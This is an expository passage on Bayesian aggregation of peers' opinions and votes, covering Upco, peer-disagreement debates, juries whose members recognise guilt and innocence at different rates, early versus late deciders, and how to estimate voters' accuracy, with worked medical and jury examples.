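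A high shared prior produces the opposite error. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends in Southern California planning a day at the beach. All three know it is sunny there 80% of the time, and none has seen a forecast. If each reports 0.8, the reports add no new evidence, and the right answer is still 0.8. Adding the three log-odds gives odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.98.

### Upco

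The uncorrected sum of reported log-odds is a rule with a name. Easwaran and colleagues call it Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", a credence being a degree of belief. If one person's probability for H is p and another's is q, both should move to

pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

In terms of odds, they multiply. With more people, the product simply has more factors. (Here p is a reported probability, not an accuracy.)

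The main alternative to Upco is to average the probabilities, but Upco has clear advantages. Suppose one doctor is 97% sure of a dosage and an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% sure. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident on hearing that the colleague agrees, whereas Upco raises both above 99.8%. The result of averaging also depends on the order in which people meet. Someone who starts at 0.3 and splits the difference with a peer at 0.5, then with one at 0.8, ends at 0.6. Reversing the order gives 0.525. Upco gives 0.63 in either order.

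Upco matches Bayes' theorem under two conditions. A report of q must be q/(1 − q) times as probable if H is true as if H is false, and the reports must be independent given whether H is true. Easwaran and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a peer who rounds to the nearest tenth. The agent expects a report of 0.8 with probability 8/55 if H is true and 2/55 if H is false, so hearing 0.8 multiplies her odds on H by 4. If the peer is cautious and mostly reports figures near 0.5, a report of 0.8 is less probable under both hypotheses, but the ratio stays the same. The margin rule is a special case of Upco that treats a yes vote from someone with an accuracy of 0.8 as a report of 0.8 and a no vote as a report of 0.2.

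The three people who report 0.5 break the first condition. Under Upco, a report of 0.5 is no evidence either way. But a person who started at 0.2 gets to 0.5 only by finding evidence for H, so each report should multiply the odds by 4. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove a general version for hypotheses about objective chances, such as the bias of a coin. Upco adds the peer's evidence to the agent's own if the peer started from a uniform prior, which with two hypotheses means 0.5. If the peer started from a different prior and the agent knows it, she can divide it out. If she doesn't know it, Upco blends the peer's prior into hers. Pettigrew and Weisberg defend the blend for cases where the peer's prior reflects some insight that the agent lacks, but a base rate that everyone already knows gives her no new insight.

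Easwaran and colleagues present Upco as a shortcut that can fail, and they give the correction for a shared prior. They also describe a failure unrelated to priors. Two people draw a coin from an urn that holds fair coins and coins that land heads two-thirds of the time. They have separate evidence about the mix, and each thinks heads is 60% probable. Upco gives 0.69, which is impossible because no coin in the urn lands heads more than 67% of the time. As with Peirce's bean, their evidence is about the contents of the container and bears on the toss only through those contents. Each person's 0.6 for heads implies a 60% probability that the coin is biased. Applying Upco to whether the coin is biased gives 0.69, which implies a probability of 0.62 for heads.

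### Whether one's own reasoning deserves extra weight

Philosophers have long disputed how people who respect each other's judgment should respond when they disagree. On the equal weight view, you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Elga (2006) defends this view in *Reflection and Disagreement*. He counts someone as your peer if, before looking into the question, you think the two of you are equally likely to be wrong if you disagree.

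In Elga's main argument, you and a friend judge who won each of a series of horse races, and you start out thinking you are equally good at it. Suppose you were entitled to be 70% confident you were right whenever the two of you disagreed. After many disagreements, you could conclude that your friend had made most of the mistakes, and so that you were the better judge. It would be absurd to learn this without ever checking a result.

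A doctor who uses the log-odds rule will often side with her own evidence against a colleague she thinks just as good. This doesn't lead to the absurd conclusion, although it resembles the favouritism Elga rules out. Suppose the prior is even, and that she and her colleague each independently get strong evidence in half of cases and weak evidence in the other half. Each is right 90% of the time with strong evidence and 60% of the time with weak evidence, or 75% overall, so a bare yes or no from the colleague is worth 3 to 1. When the colleague disagrees, her odds of being right are 9/3 (a probability of 0.75) if her evidence is strong and 1.5/3 (a probability of 0.33) if it is weak. They disagree in 30% of her strong cases and 45% of her weak ones, so over all their disagreements she should expect to have been right exactly half the time.

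She favours her own side in the strong cases because she knows how strong her own evidence is but only knows the colleague's verdict. If the colleague also reported the strength of his evidence, she would have no reason to treat the two differently. Elga's full statement of the view allows her to favour her own side in such cases. It sets your probability of being right to what you would have given before thinking the question through, conditional on the circumstances of the disagreement. If you calculate that each person owes $28 for a restaurant meal and your friend calculates $280, one circumstance is that your friend's answer strikes you as insane, and you would have said in advance that you would probably be the one who was right in such a case.

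Equal weight doesn't have to mean averaging, either. Easwaran and colleagues take the core of equal weight to be that the result must not depend on who holds which opinion, and Upco meets that requirement. The choice of formula matters for the objection, discussed by Elga, that among 99 peers your own careful thinking would count for only a hundredth of the total. In the log-odds sum, private evidence keeps its full weight however many people vote. If 99 peers, each with an accuracy of 0.6, split 49 for H and 50 against, an agent with an even prior and a likelihood ratio of 4 should still give H a probability of 0.73, because the votes nearly cancel out. A lopsided vote against H would outweigh her evidence.

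White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether a person should treat her own beliefs the way she treats other people's, as readings from a more or less reliable instrument. If so, it seems she can't trust her own convictions over someone else's without prior reason to think herself more reliable. White uses probabilistic considerations to suggest that this predicament may be less bad than it looks. In the log-odds rule, treating oneself as a thermometer means counting one's own verdict as a vote. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* pursues the same idea and argues that it fails when a person is rationally unsure what rationality requires.

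Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, accepts that two equally reliable thermometers reading 68 and 72 degrees deserve equal trust, but denies that people who have examined the same evidence are in the same position. Suppose two people study the same evidence, and one gives H a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2, which is what the evidence supports. If both must split the difference and move to 0.5, only their reactions to the evidence count, not the evidence itself. Kelly finds the result even worse when both are wrong. If the evidence supports 0.3 and they misread it as 0.7 and 0.9, splitting the difference makes 0.8 the reasonable opinion. Kelly holds instead that the original evidence still counts, along with how each person responded to it. The person who read it correctly may have to move somewhat, but not as far as the one who misread it.

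The log-odds rule includes the evidence itself in the sum, as Kelly says it should. It can't settle the dispute between Kelly and Elga, though, because they disagree about the likelihood ratio, which the agent needs before she can add anything up. Suppose a doctor reads a scan as 100 to 1 for the condition when a correct reading would be 4 to 1. On Kelly's view she should have used 4, since that is what the scan supports. Elga would ask how likely she was, before she worked through the scan, to be right about it, because comparing verdicts with a colleague doesn't show which of them misread it. The rule takes the likelihood ratio as known and does not cover an agent who has it wrong.

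Kelly's cases also break the rule's independence condition, since both people are looking at the same evidence. Easwaran and colleagues suggest applying Upco instead to the question of what the shared evidence supports. Suppose two meteorologists study the same data, which make rain either 60% or 40% probable. Each is 75% confident that the right figure is 60%, and so gives rain a probability of 0.55. If their errors in reading the data are independent, their agreement raises the probability of the 60% reading to 0.9, and the probability of rain to 0.58. More meteorologists could not raise the probability of rain above 0.6, because they would only confirm what the data support.

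### Majorities on connected questions

Pettit (2006), in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony*, argues that whether to defer depends on the kind of belief. If you remember a car going through a red light, but most of the other witnesses, as well placed as you, say the light was green, you should defer. But you should not change your mind about intelligent design or the morality of abortion just because most people you respect disagree. Such beliefs are tied to many others, and Pettit argues that every way of deferring on them goes wrong. If you change only one belief, it conflicts with the rest. If you then adjust the others to fit, the result depends on where you started. If you defer on everything at once, you can end up with contradictory beliefs.

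Pettit shows the contradiction with three people. Anna and Ben accept a claim p, Ben and Carl accept a claim q, and only Ben accepts both. So a majority accepts p, a majority accepts q, and a majority denies "p and q". Deferring only to large majorities can prevent this. If 70% accept p and 70% accept q, at least 40% accept both, so at most 60% can deny "p and q", which is below a 70% threshold. With a threshold of 60%, the contradiction is still possible.

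The argument is about yes-or-no belief, and Pettit explicitly rules out responding with a probability. The contradiction disappears with probabilities, because an agent can consistently think each of two claims likely and their combination unlikely. Suppose p and q are unrelated, each has an even prior, and each person is right about each claim 60% of the time, with independent errors. The votes make p 60% probable, q 60% probable, and the two together 36% probable.

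She would still go wrong if she applied the log-odds rule to each of the three questions separately. For "p and q", the prior is 0.25 and the vote is two to one against, so with an accuracy of 0.6 the rule gives 0.18. But if p and q each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that both are true must be at least 0.2. An accuracy of 0.6 is wrong for the combination, because when both claims are true, someone who is right about each 60% of the time will accept both only 36% of the time. The votes on the combination also add no information, since each person's answer follows from their answers on p and q. On connected questions, the agent has to work out the probability of each combination of answers.

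The rule applies to deeply held beliefs too, though a belief with a lot of support takes more votes to overturn. To use the rule, the agent needs to know how accurate the voters are. In the car example, an investigator could estimate the witnesses' accuracy by showing them traffic lights and checking their answers. There is no agreed list of correct answers about abortion to check people against, so the agent may have no accuracy figure to put in the sum.

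## When peers lean toward one answer

An investigator who tests witnesses on traffic lights might find that they recognise 95% of red lights but only 60% of green ones, because they say "red" whenever they are unsure. They say "red" for 95% of red lights and 40% of green ones, so that answer has a likelihood ratio of 2.4. They say "green" for 60% of green lights and 5% of red ones, a ratio of 12. If half the lights in the test were red, their overall accuracy would be 77.5%, and the log-odds rule would use that figure to give both answers a ratio of 3.4.

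The witnesses may lean toward "red" because they expected a red light before they looked, or because they think it worse to miss a red light than to imagine one. A lean can also come from an instrument. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, give the example of a doctor who relies on a test that over-diagnoses a condition, and so is usually right about patients who have it but often wrong about those who don't.

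### Separate weights for yes and no

Peers who lean need two accuracy figures. The hit rate, p1, is the probability that a peer says yes when H is true. The correct-rejection rate, p0, is the probability that a peer says no when H is false. A yes then has probability p1 if H is true and 1 − p0 if H is false, and a no has probability 1 − p1 if H is true and p0 if H is false. If the votes are still independent given the truth, and k of n peers say yes, the sum becomes

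posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of private evidence + k × ln[p1 / (1 − p0)] + (n − k) × ln[(1 − p1) / p0]

The votes are informative if p1 + p0 is greater than 1, which means that peers say yes more often when H is true than when it is false. A yes then adds to the log-odds and a no subtracts from them. The two rates don't both have to be above one half.

A yes and a no cancel only if p1/(1 − p0) = p0/(1 − p1), or equivalently if p1(1 − p1) = p0(1 − p0). This holds when p1 = p0 or when p1 = 1 − p0. In the second case every vote has a weight of zero, so the margin rule is correct for informative votes exactly when the two rates are equal.

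*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) derives the same sum for language models that judge other systems' output, but arranges it differently. Everyone who was asked contributes the weight of a no, and each yes then adds the difference between the weights of a yes and a no. This form shows that the number of people asked matters. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) gives an example with a prior of 0.2, a hit rate of 0.9 and a correct-rejection rate of 0.8, so that a yes adds 1.50 and a no subtracts 2.08. If two of three sources say yes, the probability of H is about 0.39. If two of six do, it is about 0.001. A doctor who hears only that "two colleagues suspected the condition" can't use that report until she knows how many others looked and did not suspect it. Colleagues who never considered the question don't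 count as noes.

### The same margin in a larger jury

When the two rates differ, adding one yes and one no to a vote leaves the margin alone but changes the log-odds by

ln[p1(1 − p1) / (p0(1 − p0))]

The product p(1 − p) is largest at one half, so voters split more often on the kind of case they find harder. A split is therefore evidence for whichever answer they are worse at recognising. List works this out for juries in which both rates are above one half. As the jury grows with the margin fixed, the probability of guilt rises toward 1 if jurors recognise innocence better than guilt, and falls toward 0 if they recognise guilt better.

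The effect is large even when the rates are almost equal. The earlier jury's vote of 507 to 493 for guilt gives a likelihood ratio of 292 if both rates are 0.60. Raising the hit rate to 0.61 lowers the ratio to about 5, because the small change compounds over 493 pairs of opposed votes. At 0.62, the same vote favours innocence by about 20 to 1. Nobody knows jurors' accuracy to within a percentage point, so a court should not rely on a narrow margin in a large jury even if the jurors voted independently.

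List also concludes that when jurors recognise guilt and innocence at different rates, neither a fixed margin nor a fixed share of the votes corresponds to the same probability of guilt in juries of every size. If jurors are better at recognising innocence, a given margin for guilt is weakest as evidence when the vote is unanimous.

Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, note that unequal rates can make the minority's answer the more probable one. They also state, too strongly, that if both rates are above one half and a fixed share of more than half the jurors vote guilty, the odds of guilt always grow without limit as the jury grows. With a hit rate of 0.9 and a correct-rejection rate of 0.6, a court should expect 90% of jurors to vote guilty if the defendant is guilty and 40% if the defendant is innocent. A steady 55% is much closer to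 the share expected for an innocent defendant, and the odds of guilt shrink toward zero as the jury grows.

### Seven yes votes that count against H

Even careful, unprejudiced peers can have unequal rates. Suppose 70% of patients with certain complaints have a condition, and every doctor knows it. Ten colleagues separately examine one such patient, and each gets a reading x that is partly noise. Readings average 1 for patients who have the condition and 0 for those who don't. In both groups they follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio for a reading x is the height of the first group's curve at x divided by the height of the second's. This equals e^(x − 0.5), so the weight of evidence is x − 0.5.

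A colleague who wants to be right as often as possible says yes when the log-odds are above zero:

0.847 + x − 0.5 > 0, or x > −0.347

Because the prior log-odds are 0.847, a colleague says yes to any reading above −0.347, which is slightly below the average for healthy patients. About 91% of patients with the condition have readings above that cutoff, but so do about 64% of those without it, so the hit rate is 0.91 and the correct-rejection rate is 0.36. A yes adds ln(0.911/0.636), or 0.36, to the log-odds and a no subtracts 1.41, so it takes about four yes votes to balance one no.

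Now suppose seven colleagues say yes and three say no. Leaving the doctor's own test aside, the votes contribute

7 × 0.36 − 3 × 1.41 = −1.7

which is evidence against the condition. A doctor who used the margin rule would get a very different answer. Each colleague is right 0.7 × 0.911 + 0.3 × 0.364 of the time, or about 75%. At that accuracy a vote is worth 1.08, and a margin of four adds 4.3. From the prior of 0.7, the correct probability is 0.30, while the margin rule gives 0.994.

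Seven yes votes from ten colleagues are evidence against the condition because that is close to the number the doctor should expect for a patient without it. If the patient has the condition, about nine of the ten should say yes. If the patient does not have it, six or seven should still say yes, because they all started out expecting the condition. In 1,000 such patients, about 31 of the 700 with the condition would get exactly seven yes votes, compared with about 73 of the 300 without it.

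| Vote (yes–no) | Probability of H with separate rates | Probability of H with one accuracy of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |
| 9–1 | 0.94 | 0.9999 |
| 8–2 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| 7–3 | 0.30 | 0.994 |
| 6–4 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| 5–5 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

A vote of eight to two in favor of the condition barely changes the doctor's estimate of its probability. A tie is strong evidence against the condition, although it counts for nothing under the margin rule.

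Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, simulated groups with the same signals and the same prior. As the groups grew, the accuracy of a majority vote approached 0.7, below the 0.75 of a single member. Large groups did worse because most members vote yes whether or not H is true, so the majority is right only in the 70% of cases where H is true. Members vote yes 64% of the time when H is false and 91% of the time when it is true, so a large group can distinguish the two cases by requiring a share of yes votes between those figures. With a requirement of 75%, accuracy approached 1.

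The doctor could also avoid the problem by asking a different question. If each colleague reports only which way the reading points, ignoring how common the condition is, the cutoff moves to x = 0.5. Both rates are then 0.69, and the margin rule works again. (This is the same repair as removing a shared prior from reported probabilities, but the colleagues have to do it before they turn their opinions into a yes or a no.)

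### When peers fear one kind of error more

Considering one error worse than the other has the same effect on the votes as a prior. A colleague with an even prior who thinks a missed case is 7/3 times as bad as a false alarm uses the same cutoff of −0.347, and so has the same two rates. If the doctor knows those rates, she doesn't need to know why the colleague leans toward one answer.

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, found in both a model and a behavioural experiment that when one error is more harmful than the other, people lean toward the less harmful one, making more of those errors in order to make fewer of the harmful kind. But high stakes don't guarantee a lean. Tump, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, simulated how such leans would evolve when a miss is up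 to four times as harmful as a false alarm. Individuals on their own and in small cooperative groups evolved a strong lean toward raising the alarm. Large cooperative groups did not, because their members also copied one another and even a small lean set off waves of false alarms. When members competed, they leaned more at every group size.

When people fear false alarms strongly enough, a single yes can outweigh many noes. In another of Marshall and colleagues' simulations, the prior is still 0.7, but a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. This might describe doctors whose yes sends the patient to dangerous surgery. They say yes to only 17% of patients with the condition and 2.5% of those without it. A yes then adds 1.90 to the log-odds and a no subtracts only 0.16, so one yes and nine noes together are weak evidence *for* the condition.

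These doctors are right only 41% of the time, because they miss most of the patients who have the condition. The symmetric rule would therefore treat ten yes votes from them as evidence against the condition, whereas a rule with separate rates for patients with and without the condition treats those votes as overwhelming evidence for it. An accuracy below one half is a reason to reverse people's answers only if they are equally inaccurate about both kinds of case.

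### Votes that carry no information

A lean can also leave the votes with no information. Suppose the colleagues again start from a prior of 0.7, but each has only a yes-or-no test that is right 65% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. After a negative test, a colleague's odds in favour of the condition are 2.33 × 0.35/0.65 = 1.26, which is a probability of 0.56, so the colleague still says yes. A positive test also leads to a yes, so the colleague says yes for every patient.

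The hit rate is then 1 and the correct-rejection rate is 0. A yes adds ln(1/1), or zero, and nobody says no. Yet these colleagues are right for 70% of patients. A doctor who put that accuracy into the margin rule would treat ten yes votes as evidence of almost 4,800 to 1, when they should leave her prior unchanged.

A colleague's vote carries no information whenever the prior is more extreme than the test is accurate, because the colleague will vote with the prior whatever the test shows. If the tests were right 71% of the time instead of 65%, each colleague would follow the test, and each vote would be worth 0.90 in log-odds. At 65%, the doctor could still gain 0.62 per colleague by asking for test results instead of verdicts.

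Voting rules can also make an expert's vote uninformative. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a committee of two who share the same aims and must choose between two answers, one slightly more probable than the other. If they agree, the committee adopts their answer, and if they disagree, it adopts the more probable one. The first member is always right, and the second is almost always right. The second member does best for the committee by always voting for the less probable answer. The first member's vote then decides the outcome, because the committee adopts the less probable answer if that member votes for it and the more probable answer otherwise. Someone who saw only the second member's vote would learn nothing about which answer is right.

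More generally, a member who cares about a committee's decision should vote as if their vote will decide the outcome, because otherwise it makes no difference. The best vote may then differ from the member's own opinion. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that this difference disappears if the prior, the harm from each error, the members' accuracy and the voting rule are all symmetric between the two answers. Without that symmetry, an agent who wants to learn from a committee should ask its members what they think rather than how they voted.

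### The first people to answer

Peers often differ in how strongly they lean, and those who lean most may answer first. Linn, Lawley and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not*, using a drift-diffusion model, a standard model of how people and animals make decisions over time. Each agent's bias is the starting value of its log-odds. Evidence then pushes the log-odds slowly toward the correct answer while noise moves them up and down at random. The agent decides as soon as the log-odds reach an upper threshold for one answer or a lower threshold for the other. The agents don't see one another's decisions.

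In a large group, the first to decide is almost certainly one of the agents that started closest to a threshold, and it chooses the answer it was already leaning toward, whether or not that answer is correct. Better evidence makes little difference, because random movement grows with the square root of time, while the steady push of the evidence grows in proportion to time. Over very short periods the noise is much larger than the push, and in a large group it nearly always carries some agent across a short distance. If the other agents start twice as far from a threshold, the probability that one of them decides first falls roughly as the inverse cube of the group's size.

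The last agents to decide behave as if they had started with no bias, because their beliefs have wandered between the thresholds for so long that the starting point no longer matters. In one simulated group of 10,000, half the agents were unbiased and half started halfway toward the wrong answer. The first agent to decide was biased and chose the wrong answer, while the last took about a thousand times as long and chose the right one.

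A poll closed after the first few answers may therefore measure only what people thought beforehand. If the most biased members of a large group all lean toward yes, the first ten answers will probably be yes whether or not H is true. The hit rate for early answers is then close to 1 and the correct-rejection rate close to 0, as with the colleagues who always say yes. A short deadline may have a similar effect. *Hitting probabilities for fast stochastic search* (2024) finds that as the time allowed shrinks, even a single decider almost always follows the initial bias, including when the evidence points the other way.

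Early answers can still be reliable. In Linn and colleagues' model, if nobody starts with a bias, the first to decide is as accurate as anyone deciding alone. In Tump and colleagues' simulations, the first to respond did better than those who followed, because individuals had gathered evidence before timing began, and those who started close to a threshold were mostly there because their evidence was strong. An early answer is therefore more trustworthy when it comes from better evidence than when it comes from a fixed opinion. Impatience can also make people answer quickly, and Tump and colleagues note that differences in how much people value speed over accuracy would weaken the link between quick answers and good ones.

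People can also start to lean toward one answer as they watch others decide. Bate, Pilgrim and Mann (2026), in *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes*, modelled agents who start unbiased and watch one another decide. The first to decide is right about 73% of the time. The early decisions give the agents who remain undecided similar, biased beliefs. In larger groups, the first of these agents to decide is right only about 65% of the time. An agent left alone in the same position would still be right 73% of the time, so accuracy falls because the most biased of the remaining agents tends to decide first.

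### Estimating both rates from past cases

To estimate the two rates, the doctor needs past verdicts on patients whose true condition later became known. Suppose she finds 1,000 verdicts from colleagues like those with a prior of 0.7:

| | Said yes | Said no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition present | 638 | 62 | 700 |
| Condition absent | 191 | 109 | 300 |

The hit rate is 638/700, or 0.91, and the correct-rejection rate is 109/300, or 0.36. Both come from reading along the rows.

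A no is much stronger evidence than a yes, although the column figures make a yes look more reliable. Of the 829 yes verdicts, 77% were right, and of the 171 no verdicts, 64% were right. These percentages also reflect the prior, since 70% of the patients had the condition. Someone who has only the column figures can remove the prior's effect by converting them to log-odds for H and subtracting the prior log-odds. This gives 1.21 − 0.85 = 0.36 for a yes and −0.56 − 0.85 = −1.41 for a no.

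The table shows that colleagues lean toward yes. They said yes 829 times, but only 700 of the patients had the condition, and they made about three times as many false alarms as misses. If the doctor knows only the total numbers of yes verdicts, patients with the condition and mistakes, she can still recover the whole table. Yes verdicts exceed true cases by 129, which equals false alarms minus misses. The total number of mistakes, 253, equals false alarms plus misses. So there were (253 + 129)/2 = 191 false alarms and (253 − 129)/2 = 62 misses.

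But even when the number of yes verdicts matches the number of true cases, the hit rate and correct-rejection rate can differ. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and colleagues miss 40 of them and raise 40 false alarms. They say yes 100 times, but their hit rate is 60/100, or 0.60, while their correct-rejection rate is 860/900, or about 0.96. The doctor should compare the two rates, not just the totals.

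Misses are often rare, which makes the weight of a no hard to estimate. If the record contains only 20 verdicts on patients with the condition and all were yes, the estimated hit rate is 1, and a single no would prove that the patient is healthy. A common remedy is to add one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to each row, which lowers this estimate to 21/22, or about 0.95.

The rates may also change in a new setting. Marshall and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating hit rates and correct-rejection rates as fixed, when good decision-makers adjust them to the prior and how harmful each kind of error is. If the doctor's colleagues moved to a clinic where only 30% of patients had the condition, and knew it, their hit rate and correct-rejection rate would swap. A yes would then add 1.41 and a no would subtract 0.36, so a vote of seven to three would add 8.8 instead of subtracting 1.7.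 The doctor should therefore estimate the rates from past cases in which her colleagues had roughly the same expectations and the same reasons to fear a mistake.

If nobody ever learned the truth about the past cases, she can sometimes estimate the rates from the pattern of agreement among her colleagues. Balasubramanian et al. describe the standard technique, the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates and the probable answers together. In its usual form it assumes that the judges are independent given the truth, so judges who make the same mistakes can appear accurate.

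If the record includes the order of the answers, the doctor can make separate tables for early and late answers. Linn and colleagues suggest that, in large groups, decisions be weighted by their order, and these tables would provide the weights. If the early colleagues said yes to 90% of patients with the condition and 85% of those without it, an early yes would add 0.06 to the log-odds, while an early no would subtract 0.41.

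## Choosing the accuracy figure

In the doctor's example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the probability of the condition from 0.80 to 0.12, so the doctor needs a good figure for p.

The best source is a record of the colleagues' past answers, but estimating p precisely takes many cases. If colleagues were right in 60 of 100 earlier cases, the standard error is about 0.05, so their true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, the whole range in the last paragraph. Estimating it to within 0.02 takes about 2,400 cases.

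The past cases also have to be about as hard as the present one, but they are usually easier. Doctors, for example, tend to ask for second opinions when a case is doubtful. Similarly, Goodin and Estlund (2004) note in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* that people put a political question to a vote because there is a good case on both sides. Suppose a colleague is right about 95% of routine scans and 60% of doubtful ones, and four scans in five are routine. Her overall record is 88%, which would give her vote a weight of 1.99, but on a doubtful scan the weight should be only 0.405.

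A very short record can make a vote look conclusive, as it did with rare misses. A colleague who has been right five times out of five would get an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, derive a weight that applies the same remedy, adding imaginary cases, in a more general form. For someone who was right k times out of m, it is

ln[(α + k) / (β + m − k)]

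Here α and β are imaginary successes and failures that represent what the agent believed about the person before seeing the record. Setting α = β = 1 treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally probable beforehand. A record of five correct answers out of five then gives a weight of ln(6/1), or 1.79, which is the log-odds of 6/7, the probability that the person's next answer will be right. Berend and Kontorovich simulated groups of five experts whose accuracies were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and these weights did best at every length of record. The raw log-odds needed about 60 past answers per expert to outperform a crude rule that weights each vote by the observed accuracy minus one half.

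The agent can use base rates to set α and β. If doctors of this grade judge 70% of such scans correctly on average, and most doctors score between 50% and 90%, the agent can set α = 14 and β = 6. The colleague with five right answers out of five then has an estimated accuracy of 19/25, or 0.76, and one with no record has an estimated accuracy of 0.70.

Someone with neither a record nor a base rate often assumes that people do better than chance. This assumption determines which way each vote should shift the log-odds but not by how much, and it is sometimes false.

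### Questions that most people get wrong

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) asked people which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes had the larger area, and deliberately included pairs that fool most people. Individuals were right 81% to 85% of the time on ordinary pairs, but only 24% to 28% on the misleading ones. Some general-knowledge questions are misleading in the same way, such as whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney.

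People who know nothing should be right about half the time, so people who are right only 26% of the time must have misleading information. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* explains this with a model in which everyone draws clues at random from much the same pool and chooses the answer that most of their clues support. If most of the clues in the pool are misleading, most people will be wrong.

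At an accuracy of 0.26 the vote weight is −1.05, so a vote of three for H and seven against adds 4.2 to the log-odds of H. But the doctor can use the negative weight only if she knows beforehand that the question is misleading, and Koriat sorted the pairs after seeing how many people got them right. Asking colleagues how sure they are doesn't help, because people's confidence follows the popularity of an answer rather than its truth. When Koriat put people in twos, the more confident person was right 86% of the time on ordinary pairs. On misleading pairs, the more confident person was right 20% of the time and the less confident 32%. The Psychologist reported that Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist at the University of Basel, thought it an open question whether any cue could identify such problems in advance.

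### Colleagues who differ, and questions of unknown difficulty

Uncertainty about p can mean two things that call for different calculations. Suppose the doctor's colleagues come at random from a large hospital where half the staff are right 90% of the time and the other half do no better than a coin, and she doesn't know who is in which half. If H is true, each colleague says yes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, and knowing how one voted doesn't change that probability for the next. For a bare count, using the mean accuracy of 0.7 for everyone is therefore exact, and a margin of ten has a likelihood ratio of (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800, in a group of any size.

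The colleagues have to be drawn at random. If she instead knows that exactly five of the ten are good and five are coin-flippers, ten yes votes have a likelihood ratio of 9^5, or about 59,000.

Even with random colleagues, the vote gives some information about who is more able. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, simulated groups whose members varied independently in ability and chose among three options. People in larger majorities tended to be more able, although the link ranged from very weak to very strong depending on how ability varied in the population. The doctor could use this to decide whom to ask next time, but it makes no difference to the present question.

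Now suppose instead that all the colleagues are equally good, but the scan is either clear or hopeless. If it is clear, everyone is right with probability 0.9, and if it is hopeless, everyone is guessing. The doctor thinks the two equally probable, whether or not the patient has the condition. The mean accuracy is still 0.7, but the votes now say something about the scan as well as about the patient, and she has to average the probability of the whole vote over both possibilities. For ten yes votes and no noes, the likelihood ratio is

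(0.5 × 0.5^10 + 0.5 × 0.9^10) / (0.5 × 0.5^10 + 0.5 × 0.1^10) = 358

A vote of 55 to 45 has the same margin, and its likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1.

| Vote (yes–no) | Each colleague separately 0.5 or 0.9 | All colleagues 0.5 or all 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 4,800 | 358 |
| 11–1 | 4,800 | 130 |
| 12–2 | 4,800 | 47 |
| 15–5 | 4,800 | 3.2 |
| 20–10 | 4,800 | 1.01 |
| 55–45 | 4,800 | 1.00 |

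The right-hand column falls because disagreement is evidence that the scan is hopeless. One yes and one no, in a given order, have a probability of 0.09 if the scan is clear and everyone is right 90% of the time, and 0.25 if it is hopeless and everyone is guessing. Each such pair multiplies the odds that the scan is clear by 0.36. After 45 pairs the doctor can be sure that her colleagues were guessing, so the ten extra yes votes provide no evidence.

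This is the same problem as in Peirce's bean example. The votes are independent given both the truth about the patient and the quality of the scan, but not given the truth about the patient alone.

### Romeijn and Atkinson's model

Romeijn and Atkinson work out the case where jurors share an unknown accuracy that can take a range of values instead of just two. The jury votes on whether Jack murdered Jill. Guilt and innocence start out equally probable, the jurors vote independently once their accuracy is fixed, and that accuracy is equally likely to lie anywhere between one half and 1. The accuracy may differ depending on whether Jack is guilty or innocent.

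It helps to work with a single quantity, g, the probability that a juror votes guilty. If Jack is guilty, g is the jurors' hit rate, so it lies above one half. If he is innocent, g is their rate of false accusations, so it lies below one half. Before the vote, g is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and "Jack is guilty" amounts to "g is above one half". After k guilty votes out of n, the probability density of g is

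[(n + 1)! / (k! (n − k)!)] × g^k × (1 − g)^(n − k)

This is a beta distribution, which peaks at the observed share of guilty votes and gets narrower as the jury grows. The probability of guilt is the area under the curve to the right of one half. By a standard identity, this area equals the probability of getting at most k heads in n + 1 tosses of a fair coin, which is easier to compute.

If accuracy is assumed to range evenly from one half to 1, a unanimous guilty vote by a jury of ten gives a probability of guilt of 1 − (1/2)^11, or 0.9995. A 56 to 44 vote by a jury of 100 gives about 0.88. Condorcet's formula, the margin rule with an even prior, ranks the larger jury higher because its margin is 12 rather than 10. With an accuracy of 0.6, it gives 0.983 for the small jury and 0.992 for the large one. The model also reproduces Laplace's chances of error for votes of 12 to 0 and 112 to 100,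 because he made the same assumption about accuracy.

Romeijn and Atkinson prove that if the margin stays the same while the jury grows, the majority becomes steadily more likely to be wrong, with its chance of error approaching one half. In the limit, the vote is therefore worthless. They also prove that if the majority's share stays the same, at anything above one half, its chance of error goes to zero as the jury grows. A margin that grows faster than the square root of the jury's size is enough for this. A steady 55% is therefore excellent evidence if enough people vote.

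The model uses the vote to estimate both how good the jurors are and whether Jack is guilty. Romeijn and Atkinson argue that this doesn't count the vote twice, because there is only one update, on g, and both conclusions come from its result. After the 10–0 vote, for example, the expected accuracy is about 0.92 if Jack is guilty and 0.54 if he is innocent, since only poor jurors could all have got it wrong.

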